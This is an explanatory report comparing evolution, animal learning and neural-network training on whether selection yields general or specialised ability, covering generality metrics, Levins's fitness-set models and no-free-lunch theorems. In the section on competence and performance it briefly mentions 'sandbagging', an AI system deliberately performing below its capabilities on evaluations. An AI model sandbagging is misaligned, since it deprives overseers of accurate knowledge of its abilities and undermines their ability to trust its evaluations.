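# Does Selection Produce General or Narrow Ability? Evidence from Evolution, Animal Cognition and Machine Learning

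## Capability profiles and the two kinds of selection

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring than their rivals, and it has produced both narrow and general abilities. Beavers have an inborn skill at building dams, and bees at building hives. Humans can learn to build either, and can pick up other skills that their ancestors never practised. *General intelligence*, a reference article on the online forum LessWrong, adds that a human can look at a dam and a hive and imagine a gigantic dam with honeycomb supports inside. Engineers now make artificial neural networks by a process that also rewards performance, and the results range from programs that only play chess to systems that write software, solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation.

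Does rewarding performance tend to produce agents that are good at many tasks or at a few? The evidence is spread across evolutionary biology, animal psychology and machine learning. A related question is whether a highly capable agent could exist without anyone noticing.

An agent's *capability profile* is how well it performs on each of a range of tasks. A *generalist* is an organism or system that performs well across many tasks or environments, while a *specialist* does so in only a few. A *selection process* is any process that shapes agents by favouring what performs better. In this report, that means natural selection, selective breeding and the gradient-based training of neural networks.

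### Capability, breadth and visibility

The phrase "general intelligence" conflates how capable an agent is with how broad its ability is. A chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else. *General intelligence* describes the opposite combination, a mind weaker than a human's that could still learn a great variety of subjects, perhaps because it lacks the special equipment humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another.

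Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, gave capability and breadth separate measures. They order tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the agent's average success at each difficulty, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Breadth, which they call generality, depends on the curve's shape. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is fully general, even if the cut-off is low. Generality is lower when an agent's successes and failures are scattered across all difficulties, no matter how many successes it has.

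In their worked example, two agents each answer 62.5% of 24 questions correctly. Agent A gets some questions right on all six tests but misses every question from one subject area, while Agent B scores zero on two tests. A looks more general if judged by how even its test scores are, but B looks more general when the questions are ordered by difficulty, because it answers the easy ones consistently and fails mostly on the hard ones. In real data from a set of letter-series puzzles, one human subject had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program.

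Other researchers define breadth by counting the kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes two such schemes. Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five levels, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. Neither scheme is a theory. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on AI risk, gives only a working description. It describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but says nobody knows how to quantify that range.

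Whether an ability is visible in a test is a separate question from how general it is. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what an agent is able to do, from *performance*, what it does in a given test. An ape that ignores a puzzle box may be unable to open it, or may not be hungry. With AI systems, the gap depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort to make a system show its best performance through prompting, tools or further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, uses the word "sandbagging" for a system that performs below its capabilities on an evaluation. It also describes AI systems that do well on tests before release but less well at real work. A test score can therefore be higher or lower than an agent's useful ability, whether the agent is a generalist or a specialist.

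### How natural selection works

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) names three conditions for Darwinian evolution: variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Suppose the ancestors of beavers varied in how readily they piled up sticks, offspring tended to resemble their parents in this, and the keenest pilers raised more young because their ponds kept predators away. Keen pilers would then be more common in the next generation. Mutation and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction supply fresh variation, and the cycle repeats without any step requiring foresight.

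A standard equation of quantitative genetics, which Grimmer takes from the biologist Russell Lande, puts this compactly:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

The change in the population's average traits, Δz̄, equals the heritable variation in those traits, G, multiplied by the slope of log average fitness with respect to them. A trait with no heritable variation does not change, however useful a change would be.

A parent passes on a genome, which is far too small to list the connections of a brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this the "genomic bottleneck" and explains that the genome can carry only rules for wiring a brain, which must specify many connections with little information. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, ask how trillions of connections can arise from a comparatively simple genome and still give a newborn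 animal a rich set of behaviours.

Animals plainly have innate abilities. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt walks within hours. Zador's most telling example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

The brain then goes on learning. Zador points out that an inborn tendency to look for trees can help a fruit-eating animal, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are. He expects selection to settle on some mixture of inborn behavior and learning. If two species reach the same adult performance, the one that is nearly competent at birth will outbreed the one that needs a month of practice. But where the world changes within a lifetime, the learner may end up performing better. Bees and humans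 differ greatly in how much they rely on learning, so whether selection produces broad ability depends partly on when it favors learning.

### How gradient-based training works

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units in layers, with a number, called a weight or parameter, on each connection. *Gradient-based training* adjusts all of a network's parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces its error or raises its reward. If *x* stands for the parameters and *U*(*x*) for the error, then each step is

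*x* ← *x* − α∇*U*(*x*)

where the gradient ∇*U* lists how fast the error would rise with each parameter, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives passages of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The error is large where the model gave the actual continuation a low probability. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training software then adjusts all the parameters slightly at the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

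Post-training refines the model, largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and is adjusted towards those that earn reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

### Where the two processes differ

Natural selection acts on a population, whereas ordinary training repeatedly alters one network, but the difference in what gets altered may matter more. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. It estimates that selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits of information per generation. Training computes a separate adjustment for each of billions or trillions of parameters at every batch of text. The page guesses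 that adding so little information forces selection towards compact solutions that apply widely, while adjusting so many parameters lets training store an enormous number of particular patterns. That would favour broad ability in animals and patchy ability in networks, but it is a hypothesis, and the page calls its own account of language models a "wild guess".

The rewards differ too. Natural selection rewards only surviving descendants, and everything an animal does affects how many it leaves. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction, averaged over a vast range of human writing, and reinforcement learning rewards success on whatever tasks the developers chose. An animal that fails badly at one vital task may die, while a network that fails at one kind of question loses a little reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued from this difference that evolution selects more strongly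 for general ability.

Some people think gradient descent should be compared with learning in one lifetime rather than with evolution. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on LessWrong (CuriousApe11, 2023), observes that evolution searches over brain architectures, starting conditions and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is a learning rule that engineers choose and apply to an architecture they have also chosen. How much this matters depends on how much of animal ability comes from learning, and a reply to the question notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role. Both comparisons may be worth keeping, because a newborn colt is the product of a long evolutionary history, while a network usually starts from random parameters. Training therefore has to supply both what evolution gave the colt and what the colt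 learns later.

Two effects determine how rewarding one task changes the rest of an agent's capability profile. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks that were not trained or selected for. A *trade-off* occurs when getting better at one task makes an agent worse at another. Selection tends to produce generalists when transfer is plentiful and specialists when trade-offs are steep.

### How far the two processes are equivalent

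Under certain conditions, natural selection and gradient descent follow the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple form of evolution:

1. Start with one network and measure its error, *U*.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is the mutation.
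3. Keep the mutation if the error does not rise. If it does rise, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where Δ*U* is the rise and β sets how strict the test is; otherwise go back to the old network.
4. Repeat.

Nothing in this procedure computes a gradient. Yet as σ shrinks, the parameters drift according to

d*x*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) ∇*U*(*x*) + random noise

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus noise. The reason is fairly intuitive. Over a very short distance any smooth error surface looks like a tilted plane. Mutations point equally often in every direction, but the test throws out more of the uphill ones, so what survives on average is movement straight down the slope. If the test rejects every uphill mutation (β infinite), the drift still runs down the slope, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

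Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks learning a sine curve. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 separately evolved copies was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. Individual runs differed from that average, and the close match disappeared once mutations were large enough.

The proof assumes a fixed measure of error, continuous parameters, independent mutations and very small steps. Real selection fully meets none of these assumptions, because genomes are discrete, fitness shifts with the environment and competitors' behavior, and many species recombine the genes of two parents. The equivalence also concerns the direction of change and implies little about efficiency. The formula for the strict test gives an average progress of about 0.4σ per mutation, while a random mutation of 7,489 parameters has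 a length of about 87σ, so nearly all of its movement is sideways.

Grimmer objects instead that the acceptance rule and its "temperature" come from statistical physics, which leaves the result "scientifically inert" for a biologist. He credits Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) with a version built on an accepted model from population genetics, and derives his own from the mathematics of large asexual populations. He argues that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a sample of the data at each step, faithfully simulates evolution once it includes the right kind of random drift, and that Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, needs a small correction first. The restriction to asexual populations greatly limits how far his result applies to animals.

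A commenter on *Optimisation*, a LessWrong post that classes gradient descent as a selective process, objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Selection, the commenter argued, needs a varied population from which some members drop out. The commenter is right about ordinary training, but selection may not require a population, since the proof by Whitelam and colleagues needs only one network at a time.

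*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) explains that a population is one way to find which direction of change increases fitness, and that backpropagation gets the same information by calculus. The Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a population's average trait into parts, including the covariance between trait and fitness. Frank rewrites that covariance as the population's variation multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient and the update becomes a step by a single set of parameters. Grimmer cautions that Frank's law fits so many procedures, including Bayesian updating, that it can be used to classify them but not to identify which evolutionary mechanism would produce each one.

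Engineers can also train a network using a pool of variants. In evolution strategies, software makes many copies of a network, changes each at random, scores them, and moves the original towards the changes that earned the most reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters without backpropagation, though reinforcement learning remained the dominant method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that evolution strategies compete with reinforcement learning in domains such as mathematical reasoning.

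The missing pool is therefore a weak reason to deny that training is a selection process. But the equivalence is only limited evidence about breadth of ability. Where it holds exactly, both methods produce the same network, and so the same capability profile. Any systematic difference between evolved animals and trained networks must then come from cases where the assumptions fail, or from differences in what each process changes and rewards.

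### Correlated abilities and uneven profiles

Much of the evidence on breadth consists of correlations between tests. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. This pattern is called a *positive manifold* when scores on different tests all correlate positively across the individuals or systems tested. A *general factor*, which psychologists call *g*, is a single statistical dimension that summarises it. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares the 0.72 correlation between verbal and mathematical ability with the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. Researchers have since looked for general factors in other animals and in AI systems.

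A strong general factor does not prove that the agents in question are generalists, as three invented systems show.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| System Y | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| System Z | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Every score falls by 10 points from X to Y and again from Y to Z. Each pair of tests therefore correlates perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the differences between the systems. Yet every system scores 60 points higher on Test 1 than on Test 3. Correlation measures how far agents keep their rank and spacing from test to test. It ignores differences between the tests' average scores, which are what make these profiles uneven. Conversely, if every system scored 70 on every test, all the profiles would be flat, but there would be no variation from which to extract a factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise describe *g* as a property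 of a population, not a measure of how general any one agent is.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares the general factor in mental tests to physical fitness. Tests of physical ability would also correlate, giving a "physical *g* factor" that corresponds to fitness. People who run fast tend to jump far, for example, but even the fittest people cannot fly. Chollet asks whether the mental factor might likewise be broad but still fairly specialised.

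An uneven capability profile in AI is called *jaggedness*, meaning large differences in one system's ability between tasks that people find about equally hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes the image from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, describes systems that are good at tasks individual humans find very difficult but struggle with seemingly easy ones. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that the systematic study of jaggedness is at an early stage.

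The definition of jaggedness refers to people because comparing scores across tests requires a common standard, and the usual one is human performance. Subtracting 30 from 90 in the table assumes that a point on Test 3 is worth the same as a point on Test 1, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that scores on different tasks are almost never comparable in this way. Suppose the average person scores 80, 50 and 20 on the three tests. System Y then matches people on every test, and its 60-point gap reflects only the difficulty of Test 3. If the average person instead scores 80 on all three, Y is extremely jagged.

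Basing difficulty on human scores makes the human profile look even by construction. *General intelligence* points out that people learn to walk more easily than they learn abstract calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow for difficulty scales that don't use human scores, based, for instance, on how many components a problem has or how much working memory it takes. Such scales are easier to construct for letter puzzles than for building a dam.

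## When evolutionary theory predicts generalists

Almost every habitat varies from place to place or from year to year. An animal that could handle all the variation would have more to eat and more places to live than one that couldn't, yet specialists are common. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, credit him with some of the earliest theory on the question. Levins reasoned that if specialists persist, adapting to several environments must involve a trade-off. He left open what the trade-off was and worked out what should evolve if it existed. His answer depends on the shape of the trade-off and on the pattern of environmental change.

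### Levins's model

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plots an organism's fitness in one environment against its fitness in another. Each form the organism could take is a point on the graph, and together these points make up the "fitness set". Along the set's outer edge, an organism can improve in one environment only by getting worse in the other.

The trade-off is weak if the intermediate forms lie above a straight line between the two most specialised forms, because a generalist then gives up little in each environment, and strong if they lie below it. Levins tied the strength of the trade-off to how different the environments are compared with what one individual can tolerate. An animal adapted to 20°C may do nearly as well at 18°C and 22°C, but one adapted to the midpoint between desert heat and hard frost will probably cope badly with both.

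The pattern of change matters because it determines how fitness in the two environments combines. In a *fine-grained* environment, an individual meets all the variation within its lifetime, like a bird that visits dozens of trees of two species every day. In a *coarse-grained* one, an individual lives under constant conditions but its offspring may live under different ones, like a caterpillar that spends its life on a single tree. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are an organism's fitness in the two environments and *p* is the share of the first, then fine-grained variation gives the arithmetic mean:

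*pW*₁ + (1 − *p*)*W*₂

When conditions change for everyone from one generation to the next, growth follows the geometric mean instead:

*W*₁^*p* × *W*₂^(1 − *p*)

A lineage's growth rates multiply across generations, so one that triples in a good year and then shrinks to a tenth of that size in a bad year ends up smaller than it started.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insect feeds on two equally common plants, A and B. A specialist on A has a fitness of 1.0 there and 0.2 on B. A generalist has 0.5 on each. The last row of the table describes a lineage in which half the offspring develop into specialists on A and half into equally good specialists on B.

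| | Fitness on A | Fitness on B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lineage producing both specialists | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If each insect feeds on both plants, the arithmetic mean applies and the specialist has the higher mean fitness, 0.6 to 0.5. If the plants instead grow in alternate years, the geometric mean applies, which is 0.5 for the generalist and about 0.45 for the specialist. If a fitness of 1.0 means four surviving offspring, the specialist's line grows by a factor of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 over two years, and the generalist's by 2 × 2 = 4. After twenty years the generalist's descendants outnumber the specialist's by about nine to one.

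However, if either plant grows in more than about 57% of years, the specialist on that plant wins, even though conditions still vary from year to year. A generalist that scored 0.7 on each plant would be above the straight line between the specialists. If the plants were equally common, it would win on both the arithmetic and the geometric mean.

The lineage in the last row does better than the generalist under both patterns. Biologists call its strategy *bet-hedging*. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, describe it as a second way to be a generalist, in which a broad genotype produces narrow individuals. Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to mature becomes a larger, fitter frog, but dies if the pond dries up first. In their model, the trade-off between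 wet and dry years is strong for maturation times between 34 and 48 days. If the best single compromise falls in that range, a mother does better by producing some tadpoles that mature at 34 days and others that mature at 48. When years are more predictable, a single type of tadpole is best.

So an unpredictable environment favours breadth, but it need not favour broad individuals. That takes a weak trade-off as well.

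### How far the model reaches

Levins reached a similar conclusion by a second route. He gave a species a fixed total of fitness, *C*, to divide among many environments, and asked which division makes it grow fastest. Under fine-grained variation it should put everything into the most common environment. Under variation over time, the best division is

*W*(*s*) = *C* × *P*(*s*)

where *P*(*s*) is how often environment *s* occurs. A species that faces drought in 30% of years should put 30% of its fitness into drought. He also tried a model with explicit genes, and got much the same result from all three. Environments that are diverse but certain favour specialists, while uncertain ones favour a broad niche. He trusted the agreement because each model simplified in a different way: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

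The models share one assumption, that a trade-off exists. The second model rules out transfer completely, since fitness allocated to one environment adds nothing in any other.

Levins applied the geometric mean to coarse-grained environments generally, but Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues apply it only when a change affects the whole population at once. If caterpillars are scattered over two kinds of tree, each caterpillar lives in a constant environment, but some are on each kind every summer, so the lineage grows by the arithmetic mean. When a drought affects every caterpillar, the geometric mean applies.

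A more serious limitation is that Levins left out competitors. If every insect eats plant A, plant B goes uneaten, and a rare specialist on B can thrive, though its advantage shrinks as it becomes common. *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2004) extended Levins's graphical method to cases where the fitness of each form depends on which others are present. In these cases, selection can push a population towards an intermediate form and then split it into two diverging types. A generalist can therefore be a stage on the way to two specialists, which Levins's graph could not show.

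Models of parasites with two kinds of host include this sort of feedback. Visher and Boots report that specialists evolve in these models when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist. Selection can favour generalists when a host has no specialist, though probably only until one evolves.

### What makes organisms narrow

The most familiar explanation for specialisation is *antagonistic pleiotropy*, in which a gene variant raises fitness in one environment and lowers it in another. For example, a variant that thickens a bird's beak may help it crack hard seeds but make it worse at handling small ones. Biologists have found such trade-offs less often than the theory led them to expect. According to Visher and Boots, the correlation between a virus's fitness on one host and its fitness on another can be negative, zero or positive.

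Some real trade-offs may be hard to see. A well-fed laboratory population may not be harmed by a trade-off that would matter in the wild. A poorly adapted organism may also have room to improve at several tasks at once. It will seem to face no trade-off until it gets close to the *Pareto front*, a term biologists borrow for the boundary at which an organism can improve at one task only by getting worse at another.

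Specialisation can also follow from disuse. If a population of bacteria never meets a certain sugar, mutations that damage the gene for digesting it do no harm, so selection doesn't remove them. The ability is eventually lost, even though keeping it would not have reduced fitness. Generalists face a milder version of this problem when each individual lives in only one of several environments. Selection then acts on each ability in only part of the population, so harmful mutations last longer. In theory, a generalist could start out as good as every specialist in that specialist's environment and still decline. A larger population can partly compensate, because it produces more useful mutations and chance has less influence over which ones spread.

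Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, propose that generalists also adapt more slowly than specialists. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 4% in one environment and has no effect elsewhere. Its advantage is the full 4% in a specialist that lives only in that environment, but averages 1% in a generalist that does a quarter of its breeding there. Other mutations help in one environment and hurt in another, and many of these can spread in a specialist but not in a generalist.

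This matters most when the conditions an organism must adapt to keep changing. A parasite with one host can keep up as the host evolves resistance, but a parasite with five hosts has to respond to all of them and may fall behind on each. An organism that does well in one place also breeds more there, which strengthens selection for traits that suit that place. Bono and colleagues cite supporting results from models and viruses, but say that nobody had tested the whole hypothesis directly.

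These explanations differ in how much breadth they allow. A direct trade-off limits breadth however strong selection is. Regular exposure to all the environments should prevent decay through disuse, so that decay need not limit breadth. Slow adaptation hurts generalists most when they are competing with specialists to adapt, and least when conditions are stable. The explanations can also be hard to tell apart, because harmful mutations that build up in unused abilities eventually produce a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that looks just like a direct trade-off.

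### When learning pays

An animal that learns can avoid part of Levins's dilemma, because the same genes can produce different behaviour in different environments. But learning takes practice time, which Zador counted against learners, and animals make mistakes while they learn. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that whether selection favours learning depends on how predictable the environment is and on the timescale over which it changes.

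"Change" can mean two things here. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a thesis supervised by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens, separates the *fixity* of the best action from the *reliability* of experience. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on either of two fruits, and only one will feed the larvae. Orange is the right choice in 90% of generations. If a fly that samples both fruits and follows its experience chooses correctly 80% of the time, an inborn preference for orange is better. If orange is right in only 60% of generations, the learner is better. In symbols, learning pays when

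*q* − *c* > *b*

where *q* is the reliability of experience, *b* is the fixity of the best action and *c* is the cost of learning, measured on the same scale. A changing world therefore helps learners only if experience remains a good guide. If the right fruit changed between sampling and laying, *q* would fall to about a half, and learning would be useless however variable the world was. When Dunlap-Lehtilä manipulated both quantities in evolving fruit flies, their interaction determined whether learning evolved.

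Eliassen (2009) found a related tension in a model of foragers deciding when to leave a patch of food. Learning was most efficient where patches gave reliable information, differed little from one another and hardly changed, but it was most valuable under different conditions. When patches are much alike, their quality is easy to learn, but a fixed rule does nearly as well as learning.

A short life leaves less time to use what is learned. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), an organism could learn efficiently within about 20 time steps, which is 4% of a life of 500 steps but 40% of a life of 50. Learning evolved less often in the short-lived organisms. The difference was greatest where the environment changed slowly or only a little, so that genetic evolution could keep up without learning. When short-lived organisms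 did evolve to learn, they spent fewer steps on it than long-lived ones, but a larger share of their lives.

Indirect evidence suggests that better learning has drawbacks in real animals too. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) note that breeders can substantially improve learning in animals from fruit flies to rats. If better learning had no drawbacks, natural selection should already have produced it. Burger and colleagues found an evolutionary trade-off between learning ability and lifespan in flies.

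Selection can also make animals learn some things more easily than others. Rats readily link an illness to something they tasted earlier but not to a light or a sound, which makes sense because their poisonings usually come from food. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) modelled this kind of bias in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*. The more reliable a type of cue has been over a population's history, the more easily its members should learn from it. Even an animal that learns a great deal may therefore have strong biases in what it learns easily.

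### Dedicated and general mechanisms in the mind

Psychologists have also debated what sort of mind natural selection would produce. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, hold that it would consist mainly of specialised mechanisms, often called modules. A module responds to a particular kind of input in a particular way, quickly and without conscious effort. For example, one might recognise faces and another might detect people who cheat in an exchange.

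Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, set out the case for modules before disputing it. They quote Cosmides and Tooby's claim that general mechanisms "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude." On this view, a creature with no built-in guidance would also face a combinatorial explosion. With ten possible actions at each moment, there are 100 million sequences of just eight actions, and almost none of them help the creature survive. Nor would it know which problems to work on. Finally, selection can build complex machinery only in response to conditions that recur over many generations, so it could not build machinery for solving truly new problems.

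Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a completely blank mind could not have evolved, but they argue that motives supply the guidance it would lack. Evolution can therefore specify a problem in detail and still leave the solution to a general mechanism. A hungry child tries things that might lead to food, rather than every possible action, and can tell that one has worked when the hunger goes away. Hunger leaves the method open, so the child can cry for a parent, repeat what worked yesterday, copy a sibling or make a plan.

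This seems to answer the problem of direction well. It answers the problem of speed less completely, because a hungry animal still has to search among many possible methods, and its motive only determines when the search ends.

A particular new problem may occur only once, but every generation can face new problems of some kind. Chiappe and MacDonald believe this happened to our ancestors. European pollen records show repeated shifts between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, with some fluctuations lasting only decades. Inborn responses could not have kept up with changes that fast. Chiappe and MacDonald's argument resembles the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains protect animals from environmental change. The cultural intelligence hypothesis puts more weight on learning from others. An unstable climate can't fully explain human intelligence,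 since many other mammals lived through the same changes without evolving anything like it.

Chiappe and MacDonald use ravens as an example. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens got it by pulling up a length of string with the beak, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but wild ravens have no history of hauling up food on strings, and Heinrich reported that the solution came suddenly rather than by gradual trial and error.

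The raven's solution suggests that a mind might be general because it has many specialised parts that it can combine. One version of this idea starts from single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it gives evolution many ways to reach the same chemical result, and therefore many starting points for finding new ones. Similarly, in a simplified electronic circuit with four inputs and four outputs, sixteen logic gates can be wired in a great many ways to produce the same mapping, and blind search finds new mappings much more easily than with four gates. A brain might likewise contain a very large set of tools and simple ways to search for useful combinations of them. Evolution could have added and refined the tools until people were able to copy one another reliably. People could then find new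 combinations through culture much faster than genetic evolution could produce them.

A brain built like a toolbox should have a lot of spare capacity. It should use less of itself as it masters a task, and should often regain a lost ability in a different way after an injury. Human brains show both patterns, but a brain built around one powerful learning mechanism might too, so they're weak evidence for a toolbox.

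Others reject the choice between specialised and general minds, or between evolved and learned abilities. Al-Shawaf (2025) calls "evolved versus learned" a false dichotomy, because the mechanisms that do the learning evolved too. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016) shows in a simple model how a general mechanism could produce a specialised skill. An animal that eats a nut comes to value the sight of an opened nut, then whatever usually leads to an opened nut, such as holding one in the right position, and so on back through the sequence. Three short equations describe the whole process, one for choosing an action and two for learning from the result, and none of them is specific to nuts.

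Genes can influence what an animal learns by adjusting how it learns. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) develops this idea. Species may share a mechanism for forming associations but differ in how quickly they form them, how long they keep them and which events they link most easily. These differences could make one species expert at opening nuts and another at hunting insects.

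Specialised adult behaviour does not by itself show that a species has modules, because a fast and reliable skill could come from a dedicated mechanism or from years of general learning. Animals with a general learning mechanism may also grow up to be specialists if their inborn preferences and learning biases lead them back to the same food every day.

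## What learning theory says gradient training favours

In his 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that animals face more pressure towards general ability than language models do. An animal has to find food, escape predators, attract a mate and outdo rivals that are adapting too, and "failing at any task means death." Developers train a language model to imitate text and earn reward, and increasingly select it for pleasing users, but failing at a task does not kill it. On his account, language models therefore have jagged abilities, in ways that depend on the details of their training. His example is that models of the time often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" while succeeding at much harder tasks.

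The argument depends on whether successes are multiplied or averaged. Suppose an animal must pass ten tests to survive. If it passes each with probability 0.95, it survives 60% of the time. If it always passes nine but passes the tenth only half the time, it survives 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 0.95 in both cases, so training that rewards the average would treat them alike, while selection for survival favours the animal that is equally good at all ten.

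But natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves over its whole life, not on each task separately, and most failures reduce that number only slightly. A fox that misses a rabbit goes hungry until it catches another. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, as a tortoise's shell makes up for its slowness. The multiplication holds only for tasks that every member of a species faces and that are deadly to fail, and an anteater might be excellent at all of those and still be a specialist.

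Tasks that an animal's ancestors never faced had no effect on selection. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a forum post, compares a land animal dropped into the ocean with a network that has learned to predict classic literature and then has to predict stock market documents. Both do badly because nothing in their past prepared them. Birds, for example, still fly into windows. Animals' abilities may look less uneven than those of language models partly because people seldom test animals on tasks their ancestors never faced.

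Karpathy's contrast is also weaker for pre-training than for reinforcement learning, which usually rewards average success. Pre-training measures error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so it penalises a very bad guess far more than a mediocre one. Giving the right word a probability of 0.001 adds about ten times as much to the total error as giving it 0.5. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, minimising this total maximises the geometric mean of the probabilities, the same kind of average that Levins used for a species living through good and bad years. However, a task that seldom comes up in text has little influence on the total, and people seldom write down how many times a letter occurs in a word.

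Another forum post, *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, argues that gradient descent should favour general solutions less strongly than evolution does. A mutation has to prove useful over a whole lifetime, during which a neuron in the human cortex may fire some 240 million times, whereas gradient descent computes what would help on single examples. A commenter replied that gradient descent averages these changes over large batches, so changes that help one example and hurt others tend to cancel, while those that help many examples accumulate. The reply seems right, but it applies only if the examples have something in common.

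### Why no learner is best at everything

Suppose a learner has seen four mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous, and has to label a fifth. If every labelling of the five is equally likely, the fifth is edible in half of those that match the first four, so the learner will be right half the time whatever its method. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more generally in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% on examples it hasn't seen, across all possible two-way classification problems. This is called a *no-free-lunch* theorem. A related theorem is that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly.

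Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that people often cite the no free lunch theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. The theorems don't establish whether real problems resemble random labellings. The paper addresses this question using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A short program can produce data with a pattern, but almost no random data. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data sets can be compressed a great deal, so they are very unlike the typical problem in the theorems.

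Neural networks also seem to favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, though the "images" had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with shorter descriptions. Even language models with random parameters gave simpler sequences higher probability.

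A learner with no built-in preferences fails, much as Cosmides and Tooby argued that a mind with no built-in guidance would. But the preference can be as broad as favouring simple answers, and that same preference can help in learning about both airline delays and photographs. This makes a general learning method possible, but it doesn't make any one trained network a generalist, because a network trained only to predict delays has learned nothing about photographs.

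### Overfitting and double descent

*Overfitting* occurs when a model fits the chance details of its training examples as well as the underlying pattern, and so does worse on new examples. Statisticians long advised using a model with enough adjustable parameters to capture the pattern, but not so many that it memorises those details. On this view, as models grow, their error on new examples should fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve.

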